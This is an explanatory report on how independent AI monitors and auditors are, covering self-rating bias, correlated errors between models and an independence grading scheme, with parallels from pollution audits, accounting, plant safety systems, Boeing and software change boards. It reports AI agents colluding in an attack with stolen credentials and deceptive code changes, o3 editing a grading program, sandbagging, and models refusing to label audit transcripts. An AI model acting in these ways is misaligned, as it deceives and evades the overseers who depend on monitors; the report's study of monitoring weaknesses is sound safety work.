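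Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, and they had few cases in which a model did something seriously wrong without prompting. The bias may be larger or smaller in current agents, which work for hours. The researchers also note that a model judging its own work leniently looks like collusion, but that these models were very unlikely to be scheming. An auditor who finds this leniency therefore can't conclude that the model is deliberately protecting itself.

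### Why a test on stored examples misses the bias

The invented company would probably test its monitor before relying on it. It might collect 500 old conversations, have people label them, and compare the monitor's ratings with the labels. If another model produced those conversations, the test could miss self-attribution bias almost completely.

When the researchers inserted patches written by a different model into the rating model's own turn, AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. The bias mostly disappeared even though the format was the same. Models apparently recognize their own work in some way, so the bias is strongest when they actually produced the action.

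If a company tested the cheap format on stored examples, the monitor would thus look almost perfect. The company would then choose an alarm threshold from those results, but in live use the monitor would rate bad conversations more favorably than it did in testing. The company would catch fewer of them than planned, and nothing in its test results would explain why.

A better test uses new conversations produced by the current agent, including some with staged temptations to break the rules, and collects ratings in exactly the format the company will use. Stored examples can still reveal bias. The researchers found some in 200 prepared scenarios involving phishing emails, fake technical support and similar hazards, even though the rating model hadn't chosen the actions. But a stored test that finds no bias is weak evidence that none exists.

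### Does a different reviewer find more?

After moving the review to a new session, the company still has to decide whether to use a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ten kinds of review on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are planted errors, and is 100% for a perfect review.

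| Reviewer | F1 | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Same model, new session | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4, from another company | 32.3% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company | 24.0% | 20.0% |

The other three F1 scores do not differ significantly from the new-session score. A second review in the same conversation scored significantly lower, at 21.7%, so asking the agent to look again is a poor substitute for opening a new session.

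The new session helped much less here than in the tests by Khullar and colleagues. One likely reason is that separate sessions had planted the errors, so the same-conversation reviewer was not judging mistakes it had just made. The new-session reviewer also didn't see the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. Finding specific errors is also a different task from giving an overall rating.

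The case for a second model is stronger when a company runs two reviews. One new-session review by the original model and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two new-session reviews by the original model found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. But on the 145 errors for which Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that is not significant. The improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from combining two models.

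Song also had no raw output for the original model's reviews and excluded one run of uncertain origin. A program matched findings to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 new-session reviews in the first run were in English. The program may have missed correct findings in those reviews, which could exaggerate the advantage of adding GPT-5.4.

The best reviewer also depended on the material. On code, the original model in a new session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. On tutorials, the original model scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%. A company should therefore compare reviewers on its own kind of work before paying for a second supplier.

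### Different companies, same mistakes

A second model is most useful as an auditor if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

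Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. This is awkward for a company choosing an agent and an auditor, because it will usually want both to be accurate.

Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated less accurate models. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked down correct answers that differed from its own. A weak auditor could therefore raise false alarms about a strong agent's best work.

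These figures show how often models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An auditor also needs to know how often both are wrong on the same case. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured this with 300 claims, giving every model the same evidence for each.

Some models judged the claims alone, while others took part in a procedure with several roles. Models in two of the roles quoted evidence for or against the claim, and an auditor assessed each quotation without knowing which side had offered it. A conventional program then produced a verdict from the quotations the auditor accepted, or no verdict if there were none. The researchers expected an auditor from a different model family to share fewer errors with the models that chose the quotations.

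In one experiment, a Gemma model replaced a Qwen auditor of similar size, which had 27 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). Changing the model family showed no sign of helping. Among claims that the large Qwen model had judged wrongly on its own and on which the procedure reached a verdict, the verdict was wrong on 24 of 52 (46%) with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 (54%) with the Gemma auditor. The difference could be due to chance.

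The researchers also measured *error consistency*, which is 0 when two models' errors overlap only as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 when their errors are on exactly the same claims. It was 0.78 between the large Qwen and Gemma models, but 0.52 between the large Qwen model and a smaller Qwen model.

One claim, that a court had jailed two named men for throwing bacon at a mosque, suggests why. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The small Qwen model and the human fact-checkers accepted the claim, but the large Qwen and Gemma models both answered that there was not enough information. The two large models applied a similarly strict standard of proof, although different companies had made them.

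The full procedure's verdicts mostly reflected the auditor's tendencies, whichever models proposed the quotations. The largest improvement came from using the small, more decisive Qwen model as the auditor and large Qwen models in the other roles. This procedure got 186 answers right, compared with 156 for the large model's own verdicts. But the small model alone also got 186 right, using much less compute.

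Pavlíček and colleagues used compressed models with extended reasoning switched off, and they had developed the instructions with the small Qwen model. Other models might rank differently. The experiment is still good evidence that a company has to measure independence and can't infer it from who made a model.

### What two reviewers miss together

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of the bad cases. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss cases independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share that gets past both is

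p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first part is what two independent reviewers would both miss, and the second is the extra amount due to correlation. In the original version of the invented company, the monitor misses 400 of the 2,000 bad conversations, so p is 0.2. The company adds a second monitor that also reads every conversation and misses 20% of the bad ones.

| Correlation ρ | Share both miss | Bad conversations missed |
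|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 272 |
| 1 | 20% | 400 |

If the two monitors' misses are independent, the second catches 320 of the 400 conversations that the first missed. At a correlation of 0.6 it catches 128, and at 1 it catches none. If the monitors have different miss rates, a and b, the probability that both miss a conversation is ab + ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)], where ρ is the correlation.

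For two models with the same error rate, error consistency equals ρ. The large Qwen and Gemma models were each wrong on nearly half of the claims. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 67 of the 296 claims that both judged, but both were wrong on 124.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) attribute this correlation to what the reviewers share. They use *substrate* to mean the technical parts an AI system depends on, including its underlying model, training data, tools, safety filters and hosting. They borrow a "common-shock" model from reliability engineering, which engineers use for backup equipment that can fail together.

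In this model, a shared part sometimes causes every reviewer to miss a problem at once. If the shared parts do this independently, with probabilities γ₁, γ₂ and so on, the chance that at least one of them does is

γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)…

When no shared part fails, each reviewer can still miss the problem for its own reasons, with probability q. The chance that k similar reviewers all miss it is

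γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but leaves γ unchanged. A miss rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.6 correspond to a γ of about 13% and a q of 8%. The invented company would then get these results:

| Similar reviewers | Bad conversations missed by all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 272 |
| 3 | 262 |
| Any larger number | At least 261 |

The second reviewer catches 128 more conversations, the third catches about 10, and all further reviewers together catch about one. A single independent reviewer that missed half of all bad conversations would catch 200 of the original 400. A poor reviewer with unrelated weaknesses can therefore catch more than any number of good reviewers that share the same weakness.

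That comparison assumes that a truly independent reviewer exists. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that reviewers with no shared parts may still miss the same difficult cases, so replacing shared parts may help less than their model predicts. They cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. The fact-checking results also suggest this.

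### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose giving each audit three grades for independence, each from 0 to 3, including one for who controls the auditor and one for how well the evidence resists tampering.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team reviews itself | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team reports to the same managers | Logs that the agent can't alter but its provider can |
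| 2 | The audited company pays a separate organization | Logs that reveal any later change, with an outside witness |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | Records from hardware that can prove which software produced them |

The remaining grade is for the substrate. An auditor that runs on the agent's own model scores 0, and a weaker model that the company trusts scores at least 2. A check scores 3 if a conventional program performs it or a person repeats it by hand.

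The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so that a firm's good reputation can't hide a weakness its software shares with the agent. Suppose the invented company pays an outside firm, gives it tamper-evident logs with an outside witness, and later learns that the firm's software uses the same model as the agent. The first two grades are 2, but the third is 0, so the overall grade is 0.

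However, the grade measures independence, not accuracy. A model's fresh-context ratings of its own patches would score 0 for substrate despite an AUROC of 0.99. A company that rejected every low-graded audit could lose a cheap and useful check. The grade is more helpful for deciding which failures an audit could have missed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a typical internal audit, with a real audit team, a second agent and logs from the provider, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a shared cause and that an internal team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault. The 5.9% follows from those assumptions and was not measured in real audits.

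A record with a high evidence grade can still be incomplete. For example, a log that is impossible to alter might cover only the first half of a conversation. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, which cases it came from, and what it leaves out.

### The agent's account and the raw record

Evidence can mislead an auditor even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six AI agents, each of which completed one step and filed a report. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps and asked an auditor to find where it entered. The auditor always ran on a different model from the agents. If an agent noticed a problem, its report described what it saw and named the step it suspected.

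In 59.5% of cases, none of the agents running on GPT-4.1 mini named the right step. In those cases, an auditor that read the agents' reports found the right step 4.1% of the time, while picking one of the five steps at random would have been right 20% of the time. The same auditor was right 60.3% of the time when it read the original documents instead.

Arslan then deleted only the phrase in each report that named the suspected step. In the same cases, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. The auditor could have answered many of these cases correctly but had adopted the agents' conclusion. More capable auditors had the same problem. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditor, deleting the phrase raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39 percentage points in cases where the agents were wrong.

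When the agents were right, deletion lowered the original auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. When they were wrong, it raised accuracy by 41.2 points, so deletion improves overall accuracy if the agents' suggestions are wrong more than about 26% of the time. With agents that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, that threshold was about 25%. Those agents were wrong in about 27% of cases, and deletion barely changed overall accuracy, from 63.2% to 63.5%. In a second simulation, of software delivery, deletion helped even more when the agents were wrong and did not clearly lower accuracy when they were right.

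Arslan also gave the auditor cases with no fault. In the 7,996 cases where no agent had raised an alarm, the auditor never accused anyone. That was the correct answer, so it doesn't show that the auditor would overlook a real fault that the agents had failed to report. But when an agent had wrongly reported a problem, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with the GPT agents and 62.6% with the Claude agents.

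Using a different model as auditor was therefore not enough to make the audit independent, because the evidence given to the auditor included the agents' conclusions. The invented company could show its monitor the agent's explanation only after the monitor has reached a provisional verdict from the payment software's records.

### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

Many of these problems arose in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages, though the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

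The investigators could not read that much in the six days they spent at OpenAI, so they gave most of the analysis to agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. METR accepted free use of the models but took no payment from OpenAI, so the people in charge were much more independent than the software that did most of the reading.

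METR warned of weaknesses in this arrangement. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators spot-checked the work where they could, but the agents had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow.

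The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, its account was even less accurate. It replied that the first agent might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

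Finally, the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected one. Copies of the model had already cooperated with other agents in activity that the copies knew was outside their task.

This experience doesn't show how much of the trouble came from using the same model, because the investigators didn't repeat the work with a different one. Some of the errors, such as the missing data, could have come from any AI analyst. METR thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them. But it also thought the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without AI, so its realistic alternative was to read far less.

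### How many problems do AI auditors catch?

Hall and Thompson (2026) followed up on METR's concern in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* by testing AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labeled for misbehavior. With the auditors set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the strongest ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had edited the grading program so that its work would always pass.

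These are good results, but the sandbagging was mostly artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed those instructions from its written reasoning. A model that hid its abilities without being told to might leave different traces. Hall and Thompson haven't yet tested whether auditors are more lenient toward models from the same company. They also found that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, which is a practical obstacle.

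But at the invented company, a 5% false-positive rate would produce 49,900 false alarms a month, and reading them would cost almost $100,000.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable where a company must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. Such estimates should work well when misbehavior is common, but they depend heavily on knowing the false-positive rate when it is rare. If that rate were exactly 5%, the invented company's auditor would flag 5.15% of conversations, and the company could work backward to the true figure of 0.2% bad conversations. If the rate were really 5.2%, the auditor would flag 5.35%, and the same calculation, still assuming 5%, would give 0.47%, more than twice the true figure.

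The company's random sample of 10,000 conversations avoids this problem if the human readers recognize the bad ones. The sample's count of about 20 bad conversations would usually vary by only four or five due to chance.

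## What has happened in other industries when checking was combined or separated?

The experiments described so far tested AI models, mostly on short tasks. Other industries have for decades either combined checking with the work being checked or separated the two, but the quality of their evidence varies. In India, researchers randomly assigned how checking was arranged and measured the results. The evidence from accounting and software is mainly correlational, the evidence from industrial plants is mostly engineering rules, and the Boeing case consists of two crashes with many causes.

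### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must send the state's pollution regulator an environmental audit every year. Each plant normally chooses its auditor and pays them directly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

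The existing system had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. But plants in this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

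The trial covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, entered a reformed system with four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
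4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the existing system, where auditors had not been told to expect it. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

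| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | About 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | About 61.5% |
| Difference (false passes) | 28.8 points | About 5.4 points |

The reform therefore cut false passes by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

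Readings clustered just below the legal limit much more in the existing system. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the colleges found that only 41% were. A company that buys AI audits could look for the same pattern. If its contract allows a 2% failure rate and every monthly audit reports a rate between 1.5% and 2%, someone should repeat the measurements.

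Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system. Differences in honesty between firms can't explain that gap, so it is strong evidence that the arrangement changed the auditors' behavior.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the existing system. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

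The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

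The trial introduced the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. Higher pay alone would not have helped much, because auditors could have kept the money and filed the same reports. Repeated readings would have been a weak incentive if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have won business. Random assignment would not have been enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

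The evidence on individual parts of the reform is weaker. When auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and the researchers tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300. They caution that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They also note that the trial lasted only two years and that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

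### Accountants who also sell advice

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. When an accounting firm also sells consulting to a company it audits, a harsh audit puts more of the firm's income at risk. In 2001, American companies began to disclose how much they paid their auditors for each kind of work, which let researchers test whether consulting fees were associated with weaker audits.

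Two papers from the following year reached different conclusions. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, looked for two signs that managers had adjusted reported profits. One was a profit very close to what investors expected. The other was large discretionary accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' judgment, such as an estimate of how many customers won't pay. Both signs were more common when the auditor earned more from consulting, and less common when the auditor earned more from the audit.

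*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant association between auditors' consulting fees and their going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not stay in business. The result held under several alternative methods.

Both findings could be correct. An auditor who gives no warning before a client collapses risks lawsuits and public blame, but few people will notice if an auditor accepts a generous estimate of unpaid bills. Consulting fees might therefore affect small judgments but not conspicuous ones. An AI vendor in a similar position might report a leaked customer database but grade borderline refunds leniently.

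But neither measure is very precise. Honest companies can have large accruals, and counting warnings doesn't show whether an auditor planned too few tests to find a problem. The companies also chose how much consulting to buy. During a merger, a company might need more advice and have unusual accounts even if its auditor is impartial.

Later research hasn't settled the question. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors of financially distressed companies in Australia gave fewer going-concern warnings when they earned more from other services. The fees may have made the auditors lenient. The finding could also support the accounting profession's argument that other work teaches auditors about their clients, because a better-informed auditor might give fewer false warnings. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which of the companies later failed.

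Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that separation inside a company can help. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one rating agency, where an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act bars a public company's auditor from also providing certain other services to that company, including bookkeeping and designing financial information systems. An auditor that kept a client's books would later have to check its own work. The act also created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them.

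Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress left that requirement out. The audited company still hires and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed such auditors' incentives.

A similar rule for AI would stop the firm that wrote the monitor's instructions from later auditing the monitor, but the invented company's tuning department could still choose a lenient audit firm. Sarbanes–Oxley dealt mostly with self-review, which is a separate problem from who pays the auditor.

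### Controlling a plant and shutting it down

Chemical plants and refineries offer the closest technical parallel, because software both runs the process and stops it when it becomes dangerous. A *control system* keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at the values needed to make the product. A *shutdown system* detects dangerous conditions and brings the process to a safe state, for example by closing a fuel valve. Engineers call them the basic process control system and the safety instrumented system.

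IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers how much a plant's control system and shutdown system may share. The first edition (IEC, 2003) allowed one system to do both jobs if every piece of hardware and software that could interfere with a safety function met the requirements for the most demanding safety function in the system. A control system not built to the standard's safety requirements had to be independent enough that it could not compromise the shutdown system.

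Combining the two is therefore legal but can be expensive, because an engineer who wants to run production software on the shutdown computer may have to develop and test that software as carefully as the safety software. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis describes the standard as "backpedaling" on separation almost as soon as it introduces the idea.

The standard's definition of adequate independence would also suit an AI deployment. It requires that neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to the ordinary software be able to cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. In the invented company, the tuner's access to the agent's prompts would fail this test if changing the prompts could stop the monitor from recognizing forbidden refunds.

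**Shared sensors.** The standard is especially strict about a device whose failure would both create a danger and disable the protection against it. Suppose a reactor's temperature sensor sticks at a low reading once every 50 years on average, and the control system then keeps adding heat. If the shutdown system has its own sensor and fails to act 1% of the time, the reactor will overheat dangerously about once in 5,000 years. If both systems use the same sensor, the shutdown system also reads a low temperature and does nothing, so the reactor will overheat dangerously about once in 50 years.

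The standard permits this kind of sensor sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. An AI agent and its monitor can similarly share a data source. If both get a customer's purchase history from the same faulty database, the agent may approve a bad refund and the monitor may pass it.

Good control prevents many dangerous situations before the shutdown system has to act. The standard lets engineers count this as risk reduction, but they must claim less than a tenfold reduction unless the control system itself meets the standard. If a dangerous event would otherwise happen once a year, engineers could credit ordinary control with reducing that to slightly more than once in ten years, and other safeguards would have to provide any further reduction. One reason the standard gives for caution is that part of the control system may itself have started the event.

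A company could put a similar cap on how much it relies on an agent's safety training. It might assume the training prevents at most nine in ten bad refunds, however well the agent scores in tests, and design the monitor and refund limit to handle the rest.

**Access and bypasses.** Operators often need to see both systems on one screen, and the standard allows them to exchange information. But operators must not be able to change the shutdown software from that screen, and a switch that bypasses a safety function needs a key or password. The plant must also normally have a manual shutdown, such as an emergency button, that works without the shutdown system's computer. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a way for a person to revoke its credentials even if the monitor has stopped working.

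Under the 2003 standard, a plant that adapts a general-purpose controller for the second of four safety levels must show through a formal assessment that the system uses no artificial intelligence and doesn't reconfigure itself while running. A monitor based on a language model would fail the first condition, and a monitor that an optimizer keeps retuning could fail the second. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) is a later edition of the standard.

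### The case for integrated products

Suppliers increasingly sell control and shutdown systems as connected products. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) divides the designs into four kinds. The last column gives a rough equivalent for the invented company.

| Design | What the systems share | Equivalent in an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No network, workstation or computer | The monitor collects its own records and has no connection to the tuner |
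| Interfaced | A simple data link | The tuner sends the monitor the current prompt version and nothing else |
| Integrated | A network and sometimes the engineers' workstation | Separate programs, administered from one console |
| Common | The computer that makes the decisions | One model or service does both jobs |

Air-gapped systems often come from different suppliers with different design teams. According to the 61508 Association, this gives some assurance, though only implicit, that the systems won't fail together. The supplier of an integrated product has to address the risk of joint failure directly, for example by using different hardware and software in each part, and an outside body certifies the result. A single supplier that has analyzed the overlaps could therefore be safer than two suppliers that unknowingly buy the same component. Two AI vendors could share a component in the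 same way if their products run on the same underlying model.

Some designs that combine the two functions also detect more of their own faults. But the association warns that these designs may need significant extra measures, and in 2017 they were still rare. It is harder to prove that the functions are independent when both run on the same processor, and connecting the systems more closely increases the risk from hackers.

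A plant that buys one integrated product is also more likely to have one team design, modify and maintain both parts. The association recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers, even when the equipment comes from one supplier.

It also points out that plants change their control systems far more often than their shutdown systems. Keeping the two apart lets engineers improve the control system without rechecking the shutdown system each time. The difference in frequency could be greater in an AI deployment, where a tuner might change the agent every night. If the monitor is part of the same program, the company has to either retest the monitor after each change or accept that earlier tests may no longer apply.

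This evidence doesn't show how many accidents separation prevents. The 61508 Association gives no accident rates for the four designs, and *Out of Control*, a study of 34 incidents involving control systems by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, didn't compare separate systems with integrated ones. The study attributed 44% of the incidents mainly to poor specifications and about a fifth to changes made after the equipment entered service. These findings suggest that a separate shutdown system is little help if someone has given it the wrong limit, and that changes to a working system should get their own checks.

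### Delegated certification at Boeing

In aviation, the government delegates some of its checking to the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some Boeing employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, while Boeing continues to pay them. One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

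Official inquiries found problems with the delegation. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees with this authority said they had felt undue pressure. It also found that some of these employees knew a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, but did not tell the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by an international panel of regulators, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

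Other failures did not depend on delegation. Boeing designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor at a time and assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a malfunction. An FAA engineer who shared that assumption might also have approved the design. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Those pilots could have misled even a regulator that did all the certification work itself, although a regulator with more engineers on the project might have noticed the deception.

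A separate expert committee, appointed by the US transportation secretary, concluded in 2020 that the delegation system was effective overall. There is no matching group of aircraft certified entirely by the government, so we can't tell from the crashes how much delegation adds to risk. The most convincing argument against delegation is that the regulator may not learn of design changes. During development, Boeing expanded what MCAS could do, and the FAA did not fully reassess the more powerful version. Regulators that delegate design checks need a reliable way to learn when the design changes, as do companies that delegate checks of an AI agent.

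### Approval boards for software changes

Software companies provide the best-known evidence against separation. Many require a change advisory board, a group outside the development team, to approve important changes before they reach customers. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, a survey report by a Google Cloud research program, examined whether this approval made changes safer.

In DORA's survey, respondents whose organizations required approval from an outside board or senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA grouped respondents by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach customers, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. An approval board could therefore push an organization toward the lowest group just by slowing it down. But DORA also looked at failures separately and found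 no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer of them per change.

DORA suggests that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger, less frequent batches, which are riskier. If a team saves up 30 prompt edits for a monthly meeting and the agent then starts refusing valid refunds, engineers have 30 possible causes to investigate, instead of the one or two they would probably have if the team released one edit a day.

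These results are correlations from a survey taken at one point in time. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already favor fast releases. The direction of causation is also uncertain. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so companies with unreliable software would have more approval boards even if the boards did no harm, or even prevented some failures.

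Out-Law News reports that 1.6% of technology changes at the firms that Britain's financial regulator studied led to an incident in 2019, compared with 3.8% of major changes. Approval boards accepted over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). A board with a high approval rate may still be useful, because most major changes work and teams may prepare more carefully when they expect a review. But a board that has never rejected anything should have to show what else it contributes. The regulator suggested that the boards may have mostly coordinated changes instead of checking them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*.

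The FCA also found evidence in favor of oversight, reporting that changes were more successful at firms with strong governance and risk management. This is another correlation, and well-run firms probably differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests that the problem DORA identified lies in a particular kind of approval rather than in oversight generally.

DORA accepts separation of duties. Its *Streamlining change approval* recommends requiring someone other than the author to approve each change, but that person can be a colleague on the same team who understands the code. The system records the approval, and automated tests look for problems before and after release. DORA warns that people far from a change may not understand its effects. Air Force representatives similarly told the National Research Council that distant checkers were slower to report their findings.

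Peer review works less well when the whole team gains from approving a change. A colleague on the invented company's tuning team could notice a coding error, but would also benefit from a higher alarm threshold. DORA's method suits changes to the agent's prompts better than changes to the monitor, because the prompts might change daily and slow approval would be a serious burden on the company, while the monitor's threshold might need to change only a few times a year.

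### What carries over to AI

The lessons about **payment and assignment** apply wherever people or companies do the auditing. A firm that wants repeat business has the same reason to be lenient about an AI agent as about a factory. A low price can be a warning here too. If reading a conversation costs $2, a firm that offers to read 10,000 for $5,000 is either losing money or not reading them all. Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI systems than it was in Gujarat, where many certified firms could take the same readings. AI auditors may need months to learn a system, so longer assignments would make more sense than a new auditor every year.

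For an automatic tuner, the equivalent of changing who pays is changing what raises its score, as in the multitask model.

**Re-checking** carries over, but random re-checks are less efficient when violations are rare. In Gujarat, about 44% of readings at ordinary plants broke the limit, so 2,000 repeated readings would have included nearly 900 violations. The invented company's original agent handles 0.2% of conversations badly. If a second auditor re-read 2,000 of the 10,000 randomly sampled conversations, only about four would be bad. If the first auditor had wrongly cleared five of the 20 bad conversations in the full sample, the re-check would include none of those five about a third of the time.

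Re-reading 2,000 of the conversations that triggered alarms would be more informative, because about 276 of them would be bad. The company would still need staged conversations to find what the monitor missed. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant again with standard equipment, but a second AI auditor may repeat the first one's mistakes.

Shared components are a danger in both industrial plants and AI deployments, but plant engineers can estimate the risk more easily. They have records of how often a type of sensor fails, and a sensor doesn't change its behavior because a shutdown system monitors it. Optimization can steer an AI agent toward failures that its monitor misses, so a low rate of shared failures in past tests is weaker evidence of future reliability for an agent and its monitor than for a pair of temperature sensors.

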